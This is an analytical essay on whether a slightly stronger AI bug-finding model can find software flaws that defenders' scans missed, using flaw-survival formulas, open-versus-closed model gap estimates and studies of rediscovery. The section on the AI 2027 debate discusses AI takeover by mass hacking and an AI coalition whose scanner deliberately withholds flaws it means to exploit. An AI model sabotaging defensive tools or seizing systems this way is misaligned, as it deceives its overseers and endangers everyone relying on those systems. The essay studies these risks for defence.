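# Can a slightly stronger AI find software flaws that defenders' weaker AIs missed?

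## The question and the terms it needs

People have long searched computer programs for security flaws, and since about 2024 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have done a growing share of that searching. A better model comes out every few months. The maintainers of an operating system might run a good model over all of their source code and fix everything it reports. If someone else runs a somewhat stronger model over the repaired code some months later, how many flaws will it find, and could an attacker use any of them to break in?

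A small lead in AI gives an attacker little advantage over defenders who scanned their software if the stronger AI finds almost no flaws that theirs missed. If it finds more than a few, the owner of the best model may be able to break into systems whose defenders did everything right with the tools they had.

### Flaws, exploits and chains

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small one that Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every large video service relies on. While decoding a picture, FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice of the picture each block belongs to, and marks empty entries with the number 65,535. Real video has only a handful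 of slices per frame, so no slice has that number. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which does. The decoder then mistakes an empty spot for a real neighbouring block and writes outside its own memory. The flaw dates from 2010, and every human reviewer had missed it, as had every fuzzer (a program that feeds a target millions of random inputs and waits for a crash).

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed. A disclosed vulnerability usually receives a public identifier called a CVE, so people use the number of CVEs as a rough count of disclosed vulnerabilities.

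An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Many vulnerabilities never lead to one. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into an exploit. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart when they share a computer. An attacker could easily use it to crash the shared computer, but the model failed to produce an exploit.

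Part of the difficulty comes from mitigations, which make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. For instance, a browser runs web page code in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few rights, so an attacker who takes over that process still has to get out of it. The attacker therefore needs an exploit chain, several exploits used in sequence because no single one gets past all the protections. In one test, Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities in a web browser and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

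### How an AI bug hunt runs

A model searches for flaws inside a harness, a program that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks its findings. Carlini and colleagues used a simple one. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work in isolated containers, each on a different file, starting with those rated 5. Each copy reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code where that helps. It then reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with an input that triggers it. Finally, a fresh copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and matters to more than "one in a million users". For memory errors,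 a tool named AddressSanitizer provides a more reliable check by detecting when a running program accesses memory it should not.

Luck plays a large part. A thousand runs of this kind over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

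The harness matters too, judging by a talk that Tony Anscombe of the security firm ESET recounts in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*. Yan Shoshitaishvili and undergraduates at Arizona State University compared their results with the 479 vulnerabilities that Mythos had reportedly found in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They found about 300 with older GPT models, about 600 after building better workflows around three such models, and about 1,000 after training on the properties of known vulnerabilities. We can't tell from these totals how many of Mythos's 479 are among the 1,000, which is what a defender would most like to know. But the results make it risky to equate a capability margin (how much better the leading system is than the defenders' systems at finding or exploiting flaws) with the difference between two models' release dates.

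In November 2024, when a single find was still newsworthy, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. By April 2026 Anthropic had thousands of candidate flaws that its model rated high or critical in severity. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the count passed 10,000 through Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early use of Mythos Preview. Microsoft's monthly security release covered 118 CVEs in May, 571 in June (208 of them Microsoft's own) and 622 in July.

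Better models explain only some of the rise in reported vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations in May was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free model use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

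### Two claims about a small lead

The question matters most in the debate about AI takeover, the possibility that an AI system seizes control from people. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research. *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, from the Center for AI Policy, says that small advantages then compound into an insurmountable lead within a few months. In the scenario's bad ending, a system named Consensus-1 comes to control the world and kills almost everyone in 2030.

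Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He accepts the fast progress for the sake of argument but objects that only the leader seems to benefit from it. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely fit buildings with sensors and air filters against a biological attack, provided that Consensus-1 cannot hack everybody else's defences and disable them at once. The broader hope that many near-equal AIs would hold one another in check depends on the same condition, because an AI that has lost its computers cannot restrain the others.

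Buterin thinks defenders can meet this challenge. He concedes that an attacker will find lots of bugs if only the attacker has a superintelligent bug finder. Once everyone has such tools, along with tools for formal verification (mathematical proof that code meets its specification), he expects developers to run them on every change and find the bugs before release. The remaining flaws would be those where the hard part is working out what people wanted the program to do, and those in components where security is not critical. He argues that neither kind would give an attacker control of "the thing keeping us alive". He seems to dismiss the first kind too quickly, because who may do what on a critical system also depends on what people want.

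Anscombe suggests a more everyday version of the optimistic claim, in which AI might one day find all the old flaws, and new discoveries would then come only from improvements to the model. He admits this may be a dream. Even if it comes true, the leader is the one with the improved model, so the outcome depends heavily on how many new flaws each improvement uncovers.

The opposing claim rests on the fact that a defender has to close every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one, or a few used together if the system is well protected. A scan that removes nineteen flaws in twenty therefore doesn't protect the system if the remaining one is enough to break in. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, makes the same point about strategies in general. He agrees that a friendly rival AI could prepare for any particular attack, but he fears that defenders six months behind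 would still lose, perhaps because the stronger system would find a strategy they had missed. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the frontier. The researcher Tom Davidson disagreed in the same discussion, arguing that a takeover that needs years of physical construction leaves time to make up six months. This is a fair answer for that kind of takeover, but it helps less against a break-in that takes an afternoon.

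Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observed in the thread that people seldom build defences ahead of a threat, even when they could. Abram Demski pointed out that in *AI 2027* the best AIs all belong to one coalition, which could supply poor defensive tools on purpose. For example, its scanner might not report the flaws that the coalition meant to exploit.

On the other side, Buterin argues that defenders don't need to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. On this view, to win, the leading AI would have to enter nearly all the systems that matter at about the same time. How hard that is depends on how much software those systems share, because one flaw in a common operating system can give an attacker access to many machines.

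A six-month lag is a bigger handicap when AI is improving faster. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away. If ability doubles every six months, a system six months behind has half the leader's ability, but if the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lag leaves it with a sixty-fourth. Kokotajlo's figures refer to a period of explosive progress, so a six-month lag measured in 2026 may be a much smaller handicap than the one he has in mind.

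### How far apart the models are

Several groups measure how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many cybersecurity benchmarks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave the newest estimate in December, using three new simulated networks with stronger defences. For general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by looking up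 when a closed model first reached an open model's score.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
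| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |

The methods differ slightly. AISI compares release dates, while the other two count back from the day of the estimate, so their lag grows until the next open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Still, four to seven months is a reasonable summary of the lag in cybersecurity. AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, and in December it judged that the newer, narrower gap had broadly held.

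A model that is only a few months behind in general ability can still score far lower on hacking tests. Kimi K3, an earlier Chinese model, was 95 days behind in general ability by Raschka's count when its weights came out. In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested its hacking skills. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). By contrast, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general ability but only four in cybersecurity.

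Defenders who can pay for the best closed models do not have to rely on open ones. For them, the relevant margin is the gap between the models on sale and the leading laboratory's internal models. Released models from different laboratories can be equally strong. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the same score on the cybersecurity index in October. But a single laboratory can also jump ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months above the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, when it went to selected partners in April. Raschka also warns that laboratories may reach a given score with private models well before they release anything.

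Most of these numbers also measure how well a model can exploit flaws rather than find them. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's index mostly test building exploits, and the simulated networks come with vulnerabilities already planted in them. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. It judged that Mythos Preview had a clear lead in building exploits but an uncertain one in finding vulnerabilities, the skill that determines what a second scan of the same operating system would find.

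## How a lead in bug finding turns into usable flaws

A second scan of repaired code can only find flaws that the first scan missed. How many it finds depends on how good the two models are and whether they tend to miss the same flaws. A short formula separates these two factors.

### Counting the flaws that survive

Take one flaw, number i. Let aᵢ be the probability that the attacker finds it, and dᵢ the probability that the defender finds and fixes it. A surviving flaw is one that the attacker finds and the defender has not fixed. If the two searches succeed or fail independently on flaw i, it survives with probability aᵢ(1 − dᵢ). Adding this up over all the flaws in the program gives the expected number of survivors:

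S = Σ aᵢ(1 − dᵢ)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender's model has a recall of 80%, meaning it finds 80% of the flaws, and the attacker's model has a recall of 85%. If every flaw is equally hard to find and the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker can expect to find 100 × 0.85 × 0.20 = 17 unfixed flaws. If instead the attacker's model finds the same flaws as the defender's plus five more, the recalls are unchanged, but the attacker finds only 5 unfixed flaws.

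How much the lead matters depends on how the attacker's and defender's finds overlap. If the attacker finds everything the defender does, every survivor comes from the lead, and an attacker without a lead has none. If their errors are independent, even a clearly weaker attacker has many survivors. An attacker equal to the defender has 16, and five points of extra recall add just one more.

| Attacker's recall (defender's is 80%) | Survivors if the blind spots are as similar as possible | Survivors if errors are independent | Survivors if the attacker finds everything the defender missed |
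|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| 80% | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| 85% | 5 | 17 | 20 |

So the defender benefits when both sides' models tend to miss the same flaws. If they tend to miss different ones, an attacker can find unpatched flaws even with a worse model than the defender's. Real models presumably fall between these extremes. The section on eight models reviewing 265 flawed code changes gives measured overlaps.

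One reason to expect some similarity in what the two sides find is that flaws differ in difficulty. Say that 60 of the 100 flaws are so easy that both sides always find them, while the defender finds each of the other 40 with probability 0.5 and the attacker with probability 0.625. The recalls are still 80% and 85%, and the two sides still find or miss each hard flaw independently, but the expected number of flaws that the defender misses and the attacker finds drops from 17 to 12.5. In general, the drop equals the number of flaws times the covariance of aᵢ and dᵢ, the attacker's and defender's probabilities of finding flaw i. This covariance is large when the flaws that are easy for one side are also easy for the other.

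Defenders can also pool their results. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that defenders far outnumber attackers and quickly share what they discover, often automatically. If two defenders each have 80% recall and independent errors, together they miss 4 flaws in 100, and the number left for the attacker falls from 17 to 3.4. If their models miss the same flaws, pooling doesn't help. A defender is therefore better off with scanners that differ from one another, especially if at least one resembles the attacker's.

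### From surviving flaws to a break-in

Breaking into a well-protected system takes a chain of flaws. Suppose an attack needs one flaw in the browser code that runs web pages, one in the sandbox and one in the operating system, and that each layer has s surviving flaws on average. If the number in each layer follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare, independent events, a layer has no surviving flaws with probability e⁻ˢ and at least one with probability 1 − e⁻ˢ. If the layers are also independent, the chance that a full chain exists is (1 − e⁻ˢ)³.

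This comes to about 86% for s = 3 and 1.7% for s = 0.3, so cutting the survivors tenfold makes a full chain about fifty times less likely. With only one layer to get through, the same cut would lower the attacker's chance from 95% to 26%. Layers do little for a defender who leaves several flaws in each of them, and a great deal for one who leaves hardly any. (Real chains come up in the section on iPhones and other heavily defended systems.)

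If the 17 survivors of the independent case are spread evenly over three layers, the attacker has a 99% chance of a full chain. With 5 survivors, the chance is 53%. But many flaws, like the one in FFmpeg, are of little use to an attacker. If only one survivor in ten is usable, the two chances fall to 8% and 0.4%. The similarity of the blind spots then changes the attacker's chance by a factor of about twenty, compared with less than two when every flaw was usable.

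Fixes can also come late or fail. Anderson, whose theory comes up below, cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. If one fix in ten fails or never reaches the machine under attack, the defender effectively removes 72 flaws instead of 80. That leaves the attacker about 24 usable flaws instead of 17 in the independent case, and 13 instead of 5 if the attacker finds everything the defender did. The defender knew about most of those 13, so the attacker needs no lead to use them.

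Programmers also keep adding code. If they introduce ten new flaws after the defender's last scan, an attacker with 85% recall will find eight or nine of them, however thorough that scan was. Scanning each change before release, as Buterin expects developers to do, would give the defender a chance of finding these flaws, as with ordinary ones, so their dᵢ would be above zero.

Assuming that the layers are independent overstates the defender's security. The same scanner may have checked all three layers and be bad at finding a kind of flaw that occurs in each. In the extreme case where either every layer has a surviving flaw or none does, the chance of a full chain at s = 0.3 is 26%, the same as for a single layer.

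Finally, the formula leaves out time. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats discovery as a race in which the attacker and the defender each have a constant rate of finding a given vulnerability. If the defender's rate is four times the attacker's, the attacker finds it first one time in five. Making the attacker 10% faster would raise that only to about 22%. The paper also includes a rate at which the defender repairs the system after a break-in, so an attacker who wins the race can still lose access, and one who expects to lose it quickly may decide not to search at all. But the paper assumes that both sides start searching at the same time. When a new AI model comes out, one side usually has it first, and a head start of a few weeks could matter more than a 10% difference in speed.

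### Why more searching helps attackers first and defenders later

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives a special case of the surviving-flaws formula. The paper examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding vulnerabilities. It measures effort in expected discoveries, A for the attacker and D for the defender, out of N vulnerabilities in total. It assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new vulnerabilities in the meantime, and that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until no vulnerabilities are left to find. As long as neither side has found them all, the attacker expects A × (N − D)/N zero-days. This is the sum above with aᵢ = A/N and dᵢ = D/N for every flaw, and with N = 100, A = 85 and D = 80 it gives the same 17.

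| Flaws the defender finds, out of 100 | Survivors for an equal attacker | Survivors for an attacker who finds five more | Value of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| 95 | 4.75 | 5 | 0.25 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort on both sides gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few are left for anyone else to find, which they call defensive saturation. They compare it to a border wall. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is much more than twice as good. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where armies leave gaps only when they are thinly spread.

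For equal searchers, the turning point in this example comes when each finds half the flaws. The last column shows that five extra finds give the attacker nearly five usable flaws against a defender who has barely started, but a quarter of one against a defender who has nearly finished. If AI pushes everybody's recall towards 100%, a fixed lead in the number of finds loses most of its value. The attacker would still have the flaws the defender missed, but there would be fewer of those too.

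*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes a "discovery divergence" in which attackers exploit the vulnerabilities they find while defenders fix an entirely different set, even if the defenders spend more on bug finding. This is a fair description of the early part of the curve, but it can't hold near the end, because a defender who has fixed 95 flaws out of 100 has left too few for the attacker's set to be entirely different. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag behind in security, argues that a defender who invests little has probably missed any given flaw that the attacker has found, but one who invests enough could plausibly find them all. Laggards and leaders can be on opposite sides of the turning point, so the same improvement in AI might protect a browser maker and expose a hospital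 with a neglected booking system.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are uncorrelated seems the least safe of their assumptions for AI. They reported that allowing for correlation or diminishing returns does not remove the basic pattern, and that correlation favours the defender. They also suggested that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than human bug hunters do. If so, automation would help defenders even before they reach saturation. They left the short-term effect open because they lacked data on how often automated tools find the same flaws. They expected defenders to win in the long run if tools could find a large majority of vulnerabilities, faster than programmers introduce new ones.

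### Sparse or dense flaws

Whether a defender can reach saturation depends on how many flaws there are. In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) discussed whether American intelligence agencies should fix the vulnerabilities they find or keep them for attacks. He argued that if vulnerabilities are sparse, every fix improves security, and people can eventually find and fix most of them. If they are plentiful, the United States and China will mostly find different ones, so fixing those the United States finds barely hinders anyone else.

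Dan Geer, another security researcher, argued that removing one flaw is a noticeable improvement if there are six, but not if there are six thousand. Geer (2014), in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, said he believed vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market by offering ten times any competing bid. It would publish everything it bought, making rivals' stockpiles worthless. He added that software written by machines might change his analysis, though he couldn't say in which direction.

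The surviving-flaws formula supports this argument only if the attacker and defender have different blind spots. Suppose the defender again finds 80 flaws and the attacker 85, but the software has 6,000 flaws instead of 100. If their errors are independent and all flaws are equally hard to find, about 84 survive, so the defender's work barely helped. But if the attacker finds the defender's 80 plus five more, 5 survive, as before. The thousands of other flaws make no difference because neither side can find them.

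Schneier thought that vulnerabilities were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. When one person finds a flaw, somebody else has often just found it or soon will. His example was Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. This seems to conflict with his remark that American and Chinese finds would mostly differ. Both can be true if people tend to find the same easy flaws but different hard ones. In that case, fixing flaws is worthwhile even though there are too many to fix them all.

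Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, went further and argued that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. Part of his case rests on Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory which implies that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is free of vulnerabilities. Spring concluded that defenders should concentrate on delivering patches quickly and building systems that withstand a successful attack, while still trying to write good code.

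The advice is sensible, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular program has an unlimited supply of flaws. It rules out only a method that works for every program, and people do prove particular properties of particular programs, as Spring acknowledges. He also argues, more practically, that a vulnerability is a violation of a security policy, and policies differ. A server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks is working as intended if its owner runs it as a public service, but it has a vulnerability if the owner meant it only for staff. A scanner given only the code cannot distinguish these cases, so dᵢ may stay near zero for such flaws even if the scanner is excellent.

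A flaw adds to the sum only if somebody can find it. Flaws with aᵢ near zero are harmless, however many there are, until a better model raises aᵢ for some of them. A jump in ability is worrying because the flaws it brings within the attacker's reach are precisely those the defender's older model had no chance of finding.

### Estimating what is left from the overlap

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed borrowing a method from wildlife biologists to settle whether flaws are sparse or dense. To count the frogs in a pond, they catch some, mark them and release them, and a week later they catch a second sample. If the marked frogs have mixed evenly with the rest, the share of marked frogs in the second sample should match their share in the pond. Catching 41 frogs and then 62, of which six have marks, gives an estimate of 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424 frogs. (A correction for small samples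 lowers this to 377.)

Two independent scans of the same code can serve as the two catches. In the worked example with independent errors, the defender finds 80 flaws and the attacker finds 85, with 68 in common. The estimate is 80 × 85 / 68 = 100, which is correct. But if the attacker's 85 include all of the defender's 80, the estimate is 85, which leaves out the 15 flaws that neither can find. A large overlap between two AI models could therefore mean that few flaws remain, or that both models miss the same ones, which would stay hidden until a different kind of searcher examined the code.

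Geer knew that his data would violate the method's assumptions, since flaws differ in difficulty and searchers differ in skill. He pointed to earlier work on software design reviews that suggested grouping flaws of similar difficulty and estimating each group separately. A related method removes the frogs instead of marking them. If one hunt catches 78 and an equally long second hunt catches 57, the decline implies that there were about 290 frogs at the start. Bug fixing similarly removes the flaws that are found, and Geer noted that a steady stream of patches might mean that flaws are too dense to deplete. However, the method requires each hunt to catch the same fraction of the remaining frogs. If a better model does the second scan, it may find as many flaws as the first scan did, or more, even though fewer remain.

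### Anderson's reliability growth

So far we have assumed that each flaw has a fixed chance of being found, but longer searches find more. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, worked out what this means for attackers and defenders. He started from the fact that testers find the easiest bugs first. Ten minutes of testing might reveal a bug that shows up every ten minutes, and a million hours would reveal most bugs that show up more than once in a million hours. The bugs that remain are harder and harder to trigger. In a large system with bugs of many difficulties, the chance that the next test reveals a failure after t tests is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code, so doubling the amount of testing only halves the failure rate.

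Anderson proved that, under these assumptions, publishing source code helps attackers and defenders equally. The same proof applies to a better AI scanner. If the scanner makes bugs five times easier to find, an attacker searches five times as fast. But if the defender has done all its testing with the same scanner, it has also done five times as much effective testing, and the two factors cancel. If only the attacker has the better scanner, it finds its first flaw in about a fifth of the time. A 10% lead would make the attacker about 10% faster.

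Anderson's formula also gives a rule of thumb for how many surviving flaws an attacker should find. When an attacker exactly as good as the defender searches the repaired code, it is like continuing the defender's own search. Under K/t, each doubling of the total search yields the same number of new flaws, so an equal attacker who searches as long as the defender did should find about as many flaws as the defender found in the second half of its search. For example, if a defender ran a model over its code 20 times and the last ten passes turned up 8 new flaws, an equal attacker who also makes 20 passes should find about 8 more. With the same number of passes, an attacker 10% more efficient should find between 8 and 9, one twice as efficient about 13, and one ten times as efficient about 28. An equal attacker who makes only one pass should find about half a flaw on average.

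By this reasoning, an attacker gains more from searching persistently than from having a slightly stronger AI. This also explains why an attacker whose AI is only as strong as the defenders' usually finds something in a large program. But this reasoning assumes that a stronger AI only finds the same range of flaws faster.

Anderson discussed an extreme case that is much worse for defenders, in which all the bugs are equally hard to find. In this example, a system has a million bugs, each of which shows up once in a billion hours of testing. Some bug shows up about every thousand hours, so an attacker needs only about that long to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours will remove about a thousand bugs, but has only a 0.1% chance of having removed the one the attacker found. In the formula, dᵢ is 0.001 for every flaw, so in a thousand hours of searching the attacker still finds,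 on average, about one flaw that the defender missed, almost the same as if the defender had done nothing.

Eric Rescorla looked for evidence of depletion in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004). In the two programs for which he had long records, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, the supply of vulnerabilities declined slowly. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, takes this as support for slow reliability growth and adds that the rate of discovery may even have been constant. Rescorla's records could not include flaws that nobody had found by the end of the study, and they come from a time when people did most of the searching by hand. They are good evidence that defenders at the time were far from saturation, but we can learn little from them about a defender who can run thousands of scans in a week.

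Anderson listed the conditions for his result: enough bugs for statistics, independent bugs, random discovery and immediate fixes. Random discovery is the condition that fits AI models least well. He noted that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, then show several bugs quickly when a second tester takes over. The first tester had blind spots that more testing by the same person would not have removed, and a defender's AI may have them too. If a flaw has a 20% chance of discovery in each pass, ten independent passes will find it 89% of the time, but if the chance is zero, a thousand passes won't help. A new model that finds far more flaws in the repaired code than the rule of thumb allows is probably finding ones that the old model would have missed however long it ran.

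## How often independent researchers find the same flaw

Rediscovery is the independent finding of a flaw that someone else has already found. Researchers were counting how often it happens among people long before anyone could run two AI models over the same code. Most of them wanted to know how likely a criminal or a foreign government is to find a flaw that an intelligence agency keeps secret for its own use. Their counts are also the best evidence on how much the flaws found by human attackers and defenders overlap.

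### Flaws reported to the software's maker

Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* that programs contain so many flaws that two people seldom find the same one. If so, publishing a flaw with its patch mostly tells attackers about something they would never have found. Ozment tested this in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which sometimes credit several people with the same find. To check whether those people had worked together, Ozment read their announcements and emailed them. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited a finder, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. Three people separately reported one of these flaws, on 6 May, 20 June and 7 July 2004, before Microsoft released the patch on 13 July.

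*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined the Chrome and Firefox bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws. Its main conclusion was that bounties are good value compared with hiring security staff. Later writers take different rediscovery rates from the study, both lower than Ozment's. CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* gives 15 out of 668 Chrome flaws, or 2.2%, while *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) cites a mean of 4.6%.

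Herr and his colleagues' own count is much larger, covering 2,679 records of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Nearly all were of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it, one of which could be the software's maker. By this standard, 340 of the flaws, or 12.7%, had been rediscovered.

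The first version of their paper, published in July 2017, gave a higher rate of 15–20% within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained the mistake later that month in *What You See Is What You Get*. They had relied on the label "duplicate" in Chrome's bug database, but many of these came from Google's own automated testing system or from one person filing the same flaw twice. They then checked Chrome's duplicates by hand, and the October revision has the lower figure. They also withdrew a claim that other people's rediscovery of flaws the US government keeps secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use. Schneier (2017) had quoted that claim from the abstract in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*.

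Some flaws had many finders, including one with 11 duplicate reports. About 20% of Chrome's rediscovered flaws had two or more duplicates, compared with the roughly 6% expected if all Chrome flaws had been equally easy to find and open to discovery for equally long. For Firefox and Android, the share was about 30%. Herr and colleagues suggest that rediscovered flaws may be easier to find. This fits the pattern in which two searchers find the same easy flaws but mostly different hard ones.

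### A private stock of exploits

Flaws that people report to a software maker may differ from those that attackers keep secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used a rarer source, the records of 207 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a private research group whose products governments use. For each exploit, analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes searching vulnerability databases and mailing lists for signs that an outsider had published the underlying flaw. They counted a published flaw as dead, even if the person who posted it thought it was an ordinary bug and didn't realise it was a security problem.

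Over the 14 years, outsiders found and published about 40% of the flaws. But an organisation with a stock of exploits would regularly throw out the dead ones, so Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share of the stock lost over shorter periods. The median was 5.76% in a year and 0.87% in 90 days. For the 127 exploits with complete enough dates, they estimated an average life of 6.9 years after the group first found the flaw, with a 95% confidence range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter would last no more than about 18 months, and another quarter would last more than nine and a half years.

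If exploits last 6.9 years on average and a stock loses the same share of them every year, it should lose about 13% a year, more than twice the median that Ablon and Bogart report. One likely reason for the gap is that losses varied a lot from year to year, and a median gives little weight to a few very bad years. The two calculations may also cover different exploits. The familiar figure of "about 6% a year" is therefore probably too low as a long-run average, and the true rate could be close to Chrome's.

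| Source | Flaws | Found again |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft, 2002–2004 | 7.7% |
| Finifter and colleagues | Chrome | 2.2% or 4.6% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox, 2012–2016 | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2015–2016 | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 3.5% (2 of 57) |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private stock, median 90 days | 0.87% |
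| Ablon and Bogart | Private stock, median year | 5.76% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private stock, all 14 years | About 40% |

A tiny sample also comes from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the agency, and the leak included five serious vulnerabilities, one of which somebody else had already found. Herr and his colleagues mention this 20% rate but warn against relying on it, since nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked.

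### Why the estimates differ

The studies stop counting at different times. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the same flaw again, so counts based on reports to the maker mostly end then. For Ozment's Microsoft flaws, this was usually within three months. In Chrome, the share of flaws with a second report was 6.9% after one month, 9.5% after three and 10.2% after a year. The small rise after three months may be due to patches ending the count rather than to a drop in rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart could follow a flaw for years because the group never told the maker about it.

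This can't explain the differences over 90 days, though. In that time, outsiders found under 1% of the private group's stock, while the rate was about ten times as high for Chrome and more than twenty times as high for Android, at 20.2%. The group kept only flaws that seemed worth turning into exploits, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups may look for different flaws from public bug hunters, or use different methods. Reading code by hand, for example, often turns up different flaws from fuzzing. Exploits the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which also suggests that it matters who does the searching, although the group had probably bought few. Herr and his colleagues doubted that the true rate was as low as 6%, and pointed out that nobody else could check the dataset, which was small and secret.

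Rediscovery rates also vary with severity. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and his colleagues that its most severe flaws were rediscovered 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels. Herr and his colleagues left out most lower-severity flaws, so the rate they found is probably lower than the rate for all flaws.

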